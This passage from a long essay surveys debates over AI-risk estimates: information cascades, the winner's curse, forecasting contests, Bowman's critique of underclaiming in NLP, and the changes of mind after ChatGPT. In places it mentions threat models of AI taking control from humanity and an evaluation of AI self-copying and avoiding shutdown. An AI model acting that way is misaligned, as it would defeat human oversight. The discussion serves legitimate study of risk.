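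Suppose twenty people read *Superintelligence* and all have trouble following the same step in its argument. If each assumes that the others understand it and says nothing, a newcomer meets twenty people who seem convinced, although none of them has checked that step.

Garfinkel thought the community's habits had made this more likely. Researchers kept many of their arguments in private documents, so a doubter could never rule out that someone had already answered her objection. Concepts such as intelligence and goals were also so vague that mistakes were hard to identify. He compared the problem to Zeno's paradox, an ancient argument that motion is impossible. Everyone could see that the conclusion was false, but by Garfinkel's account nobody could say clearly what was wrong with the argument until around 1900, after mathematicians had developed better concepts. A flaw in a longer argument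 with a less absurd conclusion could easily go unnoticed.

A few people had written detailed criticism, including the economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, and Katja Grace of AI Impacts. Garfinkel couldn't explain why this criticism had so little influence. Many other critics had hardly engaged with the book, which made it easy for believers to dismiss them. In hindsight, he thought even their vague suspicions had deserved some weight, because common sense is a useful check on arguments that rely on unfamiliar concepts.

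On the forum, Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to the discussion site LessWrong, objected to a slide in which Garfinkel suggested that the community had failed to notice important problems until recently. Dai said that he and others had raised many of them there, and that he was pessimistic about AI anyway, for reasons the classic arguments mostly did not capture. Garfinkel replied that he hadn't meant that nobody had noticed. The cascade explanation is limited by this point, because if some people knew about the flaws and remained worried for other reasons, the flaws alone don't show that the community's estimate was too high.

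A reader asked Garfinkel whether people had deferred to each other too much. "I feel that something went wrong, epistemically", Garfinkel replied, though he wasn't sure what. He remembered that a few years earlier, many people around him had thought the risk was very high and expected AGI (artificial general intelligence) to arrive soon and suddenly. Some had wondered whether there was still time to finish a doctorate in machine learning. He believed the mood had since become less gloomy.

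He thought new evidence could not explain the whole change. Many of the arguments for gradual progress could have appeared a decade earlier, and some had. Machine learning had already largely replaced older approaches to AI when Bostrom's book came out. So the community must have reasoned badly at some point, either when it was more worried or when it became less so.

Another participant, who had moved in the same circles, remembered the period differently. He recalled that several rival views already existed in 2016, and that by the summer of 2017 people at key organisations were saying that something else had replaced the Bostrom and Yudkowsky model. He could think of few people who had changed their minds in major ways. It seemed to him that younger researchers with different views had joined. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that his experience was closer to Garfinkel's. He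 had also heard the worry about doctorates, and suggested that opinion in the San Francisco Bay Area might have differed from opinion in Europe.

These are a few people's memories, and without a survey from 2016 or 2017 nobody can say how far the average view moved. But the participant who disagreed about the shift did remember excessive deference, with people spending a long time interpreting brief, cryptic remarks they had heard second-hand. A rumour circulated for a while that "people at OpenAI had short timelines", but those repeating it didn't know who these people were or how short their timelines were. The evidence that people relied too much on each other's confidence is therefore better than the evidence that this led them to overestimate the risk. Garfinkel himself doubted that the movement had spent too much on AI risk, because the subject had been so neglected.

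### Optimists who saw a one-in-ten chance of disaster

Shah had explained his own optimism a year earlier, when he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, from August 2019, he gave a roughly 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if longtermists did nothing more to prevent it. (Longtermists think that improving the distant future is among the most important things people can do now.)

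His main reason was that AI systems would improve gradually and fail in smaller ways first. He trusted researchers to fix the causes of those failures and not just hide the symptoms, as the discovery of unfair AI systems had led to a great deal of research on fairness. He also expected more powerful systems to become easier to understand, because they would use concepts similar to those humans use. And he doubted that future systems would have a separate, clearly defined goal that they pursued at any cost, as the classic arguments tend to assume. He did not base these views on AGI being far away, and thought there was about a 50% chance that it would arrive within two decades.

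In 2020, Rohin Shah used his newsletter to compare his views with those of three others whom AI Impacts had interviewed: Hanson and the safety researchers Paul Christiano and Adam Gleave. All four found the traditional arguments rather unconvincing and thought a sudden jump unlikely. They also expected the problem to become easier once people knew more about powerful systems, and trusted machine-learning researchers to work on it when the evidence became clearer. Christiano estimated that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort could bring this down to 5%. Hanson, the least worried, thought that about a hundred people should be following the problem, and that most of the money should be saved until someone had a concrete design to study.

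Much of Shah's optimism depended on gradual progress. He told AI Impacts that if AI advanced in a sudden jump, he would put the chance of disaster at 70%, though he was much less sure of this number than of his others. Combined with his overall estimate of 10%, this implies that he gave a sudden jump at most a one-in-seven chance (0.10 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.14). Someone who accepted the rest of his reasoning but gave a jump a 50% chance would have to estimate the risk at 35% or more.

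These researchers were optimistic only by the standards of their community. Shah's 10% estimate was twice the median that machine-learning researchers gave for extinction or a comparable disaster in the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, even though it covered fewer kinds of catastrophe.

When Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, posted the conversation online, she called Shah's 90% "unusually large". A commenter objected that she had given no evidence for this, and that such remarks could start an information cascade, because readers would infer that most experts expected disaster. He pointed out that a 10% chance of catastrophe is enough to make someone work on AI safety. Another commenter thought her description was broadly accurate for researchers in the Bay Area, but was relying only on private conversations. Shah warned readers not to take the number too seriously, saying that on another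 day he might have said 80% or 95%.

By 2023, Shah was working on safety at Google DeepMind. Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Rohin Shah on DeepMind and trying to fairly hear out both AI doomers and doubters*, present him as somewhere in the middle. He thought nobody had a very compelling argument that AI built with machine learning would be dangerous by default, or that it would be safe by default. He disagreed with most machine-learning researchers that rewarding a system for the right things is enough, because a system that earns the reward in training may have learned to pursue something else. But most purely conceptual arguments about AI risk did not persuade him much either, since he assumed there were counterarguments he hadn't thought of. Still, he said he would broadly support a worldwide slowdown in AI progress if someone could enforce it.

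### The winner's curse

In the 2023 interview, Garfinkel gave another reason to expect estimates of AI risk to be too high, even if nobody has reasoned badly. When people first hear about a possible danger, they know only a few facts about it, and by chance those facts sometimes all suggest that the danger is serious.

Garfinkel's example was a global disaster caused by the death of bees. Most people start out unconcerned, then become worried when they hear that bees pollinate crops and are dying at an alarming rate. If they keep reading, they learn that most of the world's food doesn't depend on bees, and they relax again. He thought researchers had gone through something similar with climate change and nuclear war, which they now consider less likely to end civilisation permanently than they once did.

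One of the hosts compared this to the winner's curse. In an auction for land of uncertain value, the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated what it was worth. The dangers that attract the most attention likewise tend to be those whose early evidence happened to make them look worse than they are. Garfinkel accepted the comparison. He thought the arguments about AI were still at an early stage, and that closer scrutiny would probably make people less worried.

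A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the correction could be. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is a probability. Suppose that dangers of this general kind typically have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. This is the prior, the estimate before anyone looks at the details. The first arguments about one of them then suggest a risk of 10%, but such arguments are unreliable. If both the true risks and the errors follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale, the best adjusted estimate is a weighted average:

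adjusted log-odds = w × (log-odds of the raw estimate) + (1 − w) × (log-odds of the prior)

The weight w is the variance of the true risks divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. If the two variances are equal, w is one half, and the corrected estimate is the average of the log-odds for 1 in 1,000 (−6.91) and 10% (−2.20). That average is −4.55, or a probability of about 1%. The raw estimate of 10% was therefore about ten times too high, although nobody was biased or careless.

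The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the errors have only a third of the variance of the true risks, the adjusted estimate is about 3.3%. With equal variances but a prior of 1 in 50, it is about 4.5%. Nobody knows the right prior for AI, and Garfinkel acknowledged that it isn't even clear what to compare AI with. A participant in the forum discussion pointed out that AI seems much less worrying if we classify it as a new technology than as a new species more intelligent than us.

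Sometimes we should not make the correction. A researcher who says "10%" may already have taken into account that most feared catastrophes never happen, and lowering her number would count that twice. If the early evidence was misleadingly reassuring, for example because current systems are too weak to show the dangerous behaviour, the estimate should be raised, not lowered. And even if 1% is the right estimate, a risk of that size can still justify heavy spending under Jones's formula.

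Garfinkel explained why someone who expects scrutiny to lower her estimate of the risk need not lower it now. He thought there was perhaps a 10% chance that the arguments would turn out to be very strong once someone filled in the gaps. If her estimate would rise to 30% in that case and fall to 0.5% otherwise, the right estimate today is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 0.5%, or about 3.5%, even though there is a 90% chance that it will later fall.

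### Yudkowsky's pessimism and the replies in 2022

While Garfinkel and Shah were questioning the classic arguments, Yudkowsky became more pessimistic. On 1 April 2022, he published a LessWrong post half-jokingly proposing that MIRI should now aim to help humanity "die with dignity". In June, he followed it with a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI would kill everyone. One was that researchers would have to make the first truly dangerous system safe on the first try, because a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

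Christiano replied the same month with his own list of agreements and disagreements. He agreed that AI might permanently take control from humanity, and that this could happen soon. But he thought Yudkowsky was far too confident, and their dispute was again about how gradual progress would be. Christiano argued that even if people have only one chance with the first system able to overpower them, they can learn from experiments with weaker ones. He also expected AI systems to contribute greatly to safety research before they became that dangerous.

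Garfinkel responded in a forum post that June, questioning how much weight people should give to Yudkowsky's judgement and listing dramatic predictions he had got wrong. In 1999, for example, Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and probably to cause human extinction. Several readers complained that the list was selective and included views that Yudkowsky had held at about the age of twenty and later abandoned. They were right that the list was not a fair picture of his overall record. But Garfinkel was making the same point as in the 2020 interview, that a person's confidence is poor evidence unless others have checked the argument or the record behind it.

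The philosopher David Thorstad took the criticism further in *Exaggerating the Risks*, a series of blog posts he began in 2022. He examined effective altruists' estimates of the danger from climate change, AI and engineered pandemics, and argued that the evidence for them was much too weak. On AI, he criticised a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had meanwhile raised his estimate of the risk from about 5% to more than 10%. Thorstad's criticism is strongest against people who present such figures as research findings. It is less effective against someone who offers 5% as a guess under deep uncertainty, because a lack of good evidence for a high estimate does not by itself support a low one.

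In 2024, the research organisation FAR AI published interviews in which Euan McLean asked 17 experts in the field what the AI safety movement had got wrong. The most common answer was that it had relied too much on theoretical arguments. Some also said it was insular and had too little independent thought. Others complained that it had helped start a race by supporting the leading AI companies. Doing so would have increased the danger, whether or not people had overestimated it at first.

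### Prizes for changing the estimate

Two funders offered money to anyone who could show that their estimates were wrong. The first was the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In September 2022, it announced prizes of between $15,000 and $1.5 million. The fund's staff thought that if developers built AGI by 2070, there was a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of it and go extinct or lose most of its potential. They set thresholds above and below this figure and promised the largest prizes for arguments that moved their estimate the furthest. They made similar offers for their estimates of when AGI would arrive. But FTX collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned, and the contest ended without a result.

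Open Philanthropy, a foundation already a major funder of AI safety research, ran a smaller contest in 2023 with $225,000 in prizes. The foundation asked how likely AGI was by 2043, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if AGI arrived by 2070. Entrants could win without moving the judges' estimates past a set threshold. The foundation received 135 entries and chose six winners, all of which gave reasons to expect lower risk or later AGI.

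One of the two first prizes went to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution, the favourite analogy for AI systems acquiring unintended goals, is weak evidence about how those systems will develop. The other went to three economists, who observed that interest rates were too low for financial markets to be expecting either explosive growth or extinction within a few decades. Garfinkel doubted this kind of argument in his 2023 interview, though he admitted that he knew little about finance. Markets are efficient partly because investors who misjudge lose money and drop out. But investors have never been tested in this way on AGI, and a fund manager who moved billions because of posts on LessWrong could be badly embarrassed if he was wrong.

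Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for criticism of its own views. The winning essays are weak evidence that those views were too pessimistic, because a contest of this kind favours arguments that are new to the judges, and these judges already knew the case for worry well. The judges also said that they did not endorse every conclusion, and that they valued some entries for arguing clearly for claims they rejected.

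## Claims about AI capability, and forecasts, that proved too low

Garfinkel thought that AI safety researchers had accepted alarming arguments without checking them. In October 2021, Samuel Bowman, then a professor at New York University, described a similar habit in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies language software. He wrote in *When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution* that researchers were repeating unchecked claims about what the software could not do, and he called this underclaiming (Bowman, 2021). His audience was NLP colleagues, many of whom had never come across the arguments about AI risk.

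People who underrate what AI can do may also be too slow to worry about it. Bowman's evidence concerns what researchers wrote about existing systems. Forecasts with known outcomes are a separate test of whether informed people expected too little or too much of AI.

### Four ways to understate what a system can do

Bowman's clearest case begins with a 2017 experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested question-answering systems on SQuAD, a set of short passages with questions about them. They wrote a simple program that added a misleading sentence to each passage. For example, if a question asked which river flows through Vienna, the new sentence might name a river that flows through another city. These sentences fooled many of the best systems of the time but not human readers.

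Bowman compared the best system in that experiment, ReasoNet, with two that came out later. A perfect score is 100.

| System | Year | Ordinary passages | Misleading sentence, harder version | Misleading sentence, easier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

In two years, the shortfall on the harder version fell from 61 points to 31, but researchers kept citing the 2017 result as if it described current systems. In an award-winning 2020 paper, the linguist Tal Linzen used it as evidence that "current deep learning systems" behave unpredictably on unfamiliar material. The claim may still have been true, since XLNet lost 20 points when the misleading sentences appeared, but an experiment on older and much weaker systems couldn't show it.

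A milder form of the same mistake arises because careful analysis takes time. Google released BERT in the autumn of 2018, and researchers were still writing about its weaknesses years later. Bowman sampled ten papers at random from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None examined a model newer than the summer of 2019, and five examined only BERT. Anyone who read widely in the field would have compared the successes of the newest systems with the failures of systems nearly three years older. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model with almost the same design, got 96% right.

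Some tests also produce low scores by design. Researchers pay people to write questions until a particular model gets one wrong, and keep only the questions it failed. A model that answers 95 out of 100 questions correctly would score zero on a test made up of the other five, and a similar model would probably do badly too. Even a careful person could score zero on a test made up of judgement calls on which she disagreed with the majority. These tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but a low score is weak evidence of a model's overall ability. Bowman found papers that cited such scores as proof that language models ignore negation, without mentioning how the designers had chosen the questions.

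Bowman's remaining case is Bender and Koller's (2020) philosophical argument, in *Climbing towards NLU*, that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They imagined an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages well enough to replace one of the writers. Then the other writer reports that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so it has nothing useful to tell her.

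Bowman accepts the argument if "meaning" is defined as the relation between words and the world outside language. But by that definition, a program could in principle translate or summarise perfectly without using meaning, so the argument gives no basis for predicting what language models will fail to do. Researchers who cited it often made such predictions anyway. Two of them used it to justify a new training technique, even though that technique also relied only on text.

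The octopus story does suggest that a system without access to meaning would fail in practice, but today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Bender could fairly answer that chatbots, unlike the octopus, were trained on a lot of text about bears. But she would then be conceding Bowman's point, because a system's usefulness would depend on what its training text contains, not on whether it has access to meaning.

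### Honest caution or self-promotion

Bowman blamed underclaiming mainly on a well-meant reaction against hype. Researchers had often seen an impressive test score followed by a disappointing product, and he thought it rational for them to distrust good news. In Potts's *Podcast episode* with Bowman (2023), he recalled colleagues who saw exaggeration as close to misconduct but understatement as excusable or even desirable.

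A commenter on an early draft of the paper proposed less flattering motives, saying that academics in many fields make existing methods look bad to make their own new methods look better. They also need a problem to solve, and an old finding of failure gives them one. Often they copy a citation without rereading the work. The commenter pointed out that it would be strange for someone to fight hype by saying language systems can't do something, and then present a new system that does it.

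Another reader gave the example of a team that reported its new model for moral judgements was right 91% of the time, against 52% for GPT-3, which was about chance. The team's summary left out that GPT-3 reached roughly 84% when given better instructions and some examples.

Bowman largely agreed. He had preferred the charitable explanation partly because he didn't want to lose the readers he was criticising, and he admitted that it was implausible in some cases. But he added that much of NLP research now consisted of analysing models, where researchers are less tempted to disparage rival systems.

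If the commenter was right, many of these authors were underclaiming and overclaiming in the same sentence. Their papers would then be poor evidence that NLP researchers had a low opinion of AI in general, though readers could still form that opinion from reading them.

### What Bowman feared, and what he proposed

Bowman thought that researchers trying to stop a company from using a harmful system could hurt their case by calling it useless. For example, if a bank finds that a language model sorts customer complaints quickly and well, its managers will trust that experience over researchers who say the model doesn't understand language. The managers may then also ignore an accurate warning that the model treats some groups of customers unfairly, especially since the bank is not the one being harmed.

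Bowman was also concerned about more capable future systems. His paper introduced NLP researchers to the classic arguments for AI risk and to the worry that companies with very capable AI might escape all outside control. He did not call any of these arguments conclusive. But if they are right, people need to notice dangerous abilities well before the systems are in use, and a field that habitually understates what its systems can do will notice late. If the arguments are wrong, researchers who know language models well are in a good position to correct them. Bowman observed that NLP researchers and AI risk researchers had hardly any contact.

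Most of Bowman's remedies were modest. He wanted reviewers to demand as much evidence for claims that a model can't do something as for claims that it can. He also proposed that anyone reporting a failure should name the kind of model that failed and state whether it is much weaker than the best available and whether the test was designed to trick it. He limited this proposal to failures because he thought old successes were less likely to mislead, since developers try to preserve successes and eliminate failures in each new model. His more ambitious proposals were tools for repeating old analyses on new models, and better forecasts of what the next models will do.

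### The case that overclaiming does more harm

Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who had helped supervise Bowman's doctorate, worried about a different audience. He got emails from people who wanted to use language software for purposes it couldn't serve. Someone might want to rate job applicants, for example, with a model his group had trained on film reviews. Potts was tempted to tell them the whole idea was hopeless, even if this understated what AI could do for them, because it might prevent real harm.

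Bowman replied that he had been writing about how researchers talk to each other, not to the public. He also thought an accurate answer would be enough, since it is easy to show rigorously that a film-review model is unfit to judge applicants. Potts mostly agreed. He said he winces when someone cites a 2017 paper to show that models can't handle negation, or casually claims that models have "solved" a basic task such as labelling parts of speech.

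The strongest evidence for Potts's concern comes from software already in use. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) examined 283 reported cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the failure of an AI or data-driven system caused harm. In Michigan, a system for detecting benefit fraud falsely flagged more than 20,000 people, one of whom had to file for bankruptcy. New York's transit authority continued a trial of facial recognition despite a reported error rate of 100%. Some products were designed for impossible tasks, such as telling from a person's face whether they are a criminal. Others had design faults, broke down under real conditions or never had the abilities their sellers advertised.

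Raji and colleagues think that critics of AI often make the same mistake as its sellers by assuming that it works. Guidelines on AI ethics cover fairness, explainability and abuse, but rarely whether a system works. If it doesn't, there is no benefit to weigh against the harm, and it should not be on the market.

The collection includes only cases in which a system had failed, so it can't show how often AI fails. Many of the systems also had little in common with the language models that Bowman discussed. A sales team can exaggerate what a fraud detector does while a professor underrates a language model, and Bowman thought hype was probably at its worst in advertising and the media. He was writing about one group's errors and never claimed that society as a whole expected too little of AI.

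Emily Bender was a leading voice among those more worried about overclaiming. She and Koller had written their paper because others were describing successful models as "understanding" language. TIME quotes her as saying that a machine-learning system can't learn what isn't in its training data: "Otherwise you're expecting magic." She also argued that the popular benchmarks researchers use to measure progress suggest a general ability when they measure performance on one particular dataset, according to *AI off the Rails*, the Princeton Center for Digital Humanities' account of one of her talks.

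Her criticism also limits what forecasts can show, because most forecasts with known outcomes are about benchmark scores. A forecaster who underestimates a system's score on a mathematics test has underestimated a real ability, but may still be right about how useful the system will be to an engineer or a hospital.

### Steinhardt's forecasts of mathematics and exam scores

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, announced a forecasting contest on four benchmarks. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per benchmark, and had to give a range of likely results as well as a best guess. Two benchmarks mainly tested language models: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. The other two tested whether systems could recognise actions in videos, and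 whether they could still classify pictures subtly altered to confuse them.

| Benchmark | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Best actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were outside the forecasters' 90% ranges, which should contain the true answer nine times out of ten. If the four questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would miss two or more of them only about 5% of the time. But both misses involved language models, so they may have had the same cause.

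When the contest began, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. At least one person had told Steinhardt's group, which created the benchmark, that it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond any model. The forecasters expected scores of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that pace surprisingly fast. On the day the 2022 question closed, Google published a model that scored 50.3%. If Google had published it a day later, the 2022 forecast would have looked much better, but the 2023 forecast would already have been far too low.

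The prizes came to only about $20 per person per question, so the forecasters may not have tried very hard. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, around $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that AI would score above 50.3% by 2026, and AI reached that score in 2022.

A reader of Steinhardt's results pointed out, with hindsight, that the forecasters could have allowed for a large jump on MATH, because few people had yet tried to solve it with language models and scores on new benchmarks sometimes rise very quickly. Scores on one earlier language test had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

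Steinhardt thought most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse than the forecasters, though he had no recorded predictions to prove it. His own expectations had been lower than the forecasters', and he believed most of his colleagues' were lower still.

A year later, *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reported that the MATH score fell within Hypermind's new forecast range, but the MMLU score was again far outside its range. The MMLU forecasts from Steinhardt and the public forecasting site Metaculus were closer, even though the Hypermind forecasters made theirs a month later and could have read Steinhardt's first.

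More recent forecasts of this kind have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews predictions of 2025 scores on several benchmarks. The median forecasts were about right for advanced mathematics and AI research tasks, and fairly close for programming and computer use. As in 2022, the large error was an underestimate, this time of 20 percentage points on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Some forecasters had relied on a general sense that the test was hard instead of on the trend in its scores, and others had expected companies to keep high scores quiet.

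### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast both near-term events and the largest dangers to humanity, which benchmark forecasts don't cover. About half were superforecasters, and the others were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general.

The tournament ran from June to October, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages: participants worked alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Because they could not reward a correct prediction of extinction, on long-range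 questions they rewarded participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters would answer.

The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Their median estimates were 2.13% and 12%, respectively, for a lesser catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The two groups' views hardly converged after months of discussion, even with money offered for persuading others.

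Many people gave more weight to the superforecasters' number because superforecasters have a record of being right, though they earned it mostly on questions about politics and economics that resolved within a year or two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the two groups on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. These covered renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons as well as AI.

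The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The table shows the probability each group gave in 2022 to outcomes that later occurred. QuALITY is a test of understanding long texts.

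| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Metaculus forecasters had also expected this too late: in the summer of 2022, just after the jump in scores on the MATH benchmark, they still thought it was about seven years away.

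The group that gave the lower estimate of AI risk also underestimated AI progress more. But when the institute compared individual participants, it found no clear relationship between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of existential risk, so neither the more worried nor the less worried participants were reliably better forecasters.

The test was also fairly weak. All four results in the table depend on how fast language models improved, so they count as far fewer than four independent mistakes. Most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and skill at predicting the price of green hydrogen may not help anyone estimate the chance of losing control of an AI system. A forecaster could also have estimated AI progress well by luck, and with so few questions it is hard to tell luck from skill.

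The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose comparison of experts with the public appears above. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition is demanding, because the AI has to outperform the top tenth of professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. If the panel does agree by then, the median expert expects it to happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, so superforecasters no longer give the later date.

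The institute judged in another 2026 report, based on recent benchmark results, that its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. If so, experts were making the same kind of error four years after the tournament. However, nobody can yet score a forecast for 2050, and a person can underestimate next year's benchmark results and still be right that AI will take decades to be able to do the hardest jobs.

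### Forecasts that ran too fast

The best-known recent example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It describes, almost month by month, how AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than humans by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and his co-authors chose 2027 because they thought it was the most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

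In early 2026, the forecasters graded their scenario's predictions for 2025. They judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on track, but that progress on the measurable ones had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They had expected AI agents to solve 85% of the problems in a well-known programming benchmark by the middle of 2025, and the best system that summer solved about 75%. At 65% of the scenario's pace, events it places 33 months after publication, at the end of 2027, would take about 51 months and arrive in the middle of 2029. A single year is a short period from which to project such a delay, and the forecasters were grading themselves, though they did report an error that counted against them.

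In 2020, Metaculus forecasters expected the first general AI system to be announced in about fifty years. At the end of 2024, their median date was about 2031, and by July 2026 it had moved to October 2032. That delay is small compared with the earlier change, and it is weak evidence that the 2031 date was wrong. If a forecaster always gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in the next year, her median date is always about six and a half years away, so it moves one year later for every year that passes without AGI. The shift on Metaculus was about that large.

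Some older predictions were much further off. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Radiologists are still in demand a decade later. Hinton's prediction was about an entire profession, whereas Steinhardt's forecasters predicted a score on a fixed set of problems. A system can get much better at reading scans and still be unable to do everything a hospital needs from a radiologist.

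The same people could easily underestimate how soon a system will pass a test and overestimate how soon passing it will change the world. Forecasters in Steinhardt's contest underestimated mathematical ability but overestimated robustness, meaning how reliably systems work under pressure. Their robustness forecast, which was for altered pictures, was the only one that proved too high.

Among forecasts with clear outcomes, the largest errors in 2021 and 2022 were underestimates of language models. Later forecasts have been closer, with errors in both directions. The underestimates support Bowman's suspicion that informed people were underrating language models when he wrote, though the forecasters may not have read the papers he criticised.

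### From underrated ability to underrated danger

The chance of an AI catastrophe in a given period is roughly the product of two probabilities:

risk = P(dangerous systems arrive) × P(catastrophe, if they arrive)

Benchmark scores are mainly evidence about whether highly capable AI systems will arrive, rather than whether they would cause a catastrophe. If someone is 90% sure that such systems will arrive by 2100, and thinks they would then have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, her estimate of the risk is 4.5%. If rapid progress convinces her that they will certainly arrive, her estimate rises only to 5%.

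The superforecasters in the tournament were in a similar position, giving about a 75% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2100. If extinction by AI requires such a system, their extinction estimate of 0.38% implies about a 0.5% chance that the system would cause extinction once it existed. Certainty about its arrival would have raised their estimate only to that 0.5%, a sixth of the experts' 3%, so the two groups disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do.

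Faster progress could also change the second probability. It leaves researchers less time to learn how to control advanced systems. The result for altered pictures was a small sign that reliability was not keeping up with ability, but that benchmark tests image classifiers and has little to do with whether a system pursues the wrong goal. A more capable system may, however, be easier to instruct, or may help researchers find faults in other systems. Someone who learns that AI is advancing faster than she thought has to decide which of these effects is stronger, and MATH scores don't measure that.

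A person's record of forecasting AI capability also doesn't show how well she judges its danger. The individual results from the tournament don't show a link between the two, and someone can underestimate AI's mathematical ability for reasons unrelated to safety. Both judgements may still come from a general reluctance to believe that technology will change much. If they do, a series of forecasts that proved too low is a reason for her to reconsider her estimate of the risk as well.

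The Forecasting Research Institute later looked for near-term evidence that could settle the disagreement. It brought together 22 people, one group concerned about AI and the other sceptical. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics' lack of concern about this century therefore seems to depend partly on their expecting slow change, and faster progress should make them more concerned.

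The participants then looked for the questions with answers due by 2030 that would most change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. This tests danger much more directly than a mathematics exam does, but the participants expected the answer to one of their top questions to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

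## Why worry rose after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and whether the rise was justified

The forecasters in that exercise expected even striking evidence to change their minds very little. But three famous scientists, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Douglas Hofstadter, changed theirs a great deal in the first half of 2023. Hinton and Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's most prestigious prize, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, the technology behind language models. Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about minds and machines that inspired some readers to go into AI. Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter had all long thought that machines as intelligent as people were far off.

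### Three changes of mind

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls that when ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its mistakes and found some. Over the next month or two he grew more and more impressed, because the program had largely mastered language. GPT-4 was then clearly better at deliberate reasoning. He and others had published arguments that such reasoning needed some missing ingredient, yet OpenAI had probably just used more computing power and more or better data. Bengio had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, but he now expected it in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

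Bengio signed the pause letter in March 2023. He told WNYC Studios about the "unexpected and rapid rise" in what AI systems could do. In *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*, Matuschak (2023) quotes him as saying that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier. As he read more about AI safety, he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

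Hinton said in May that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, as Fortune (2023) reported. One cause was that PaLM, a Google language model, explained why a joke he had made up was funny. For years he had told people that it would be a long time before AI could do that.

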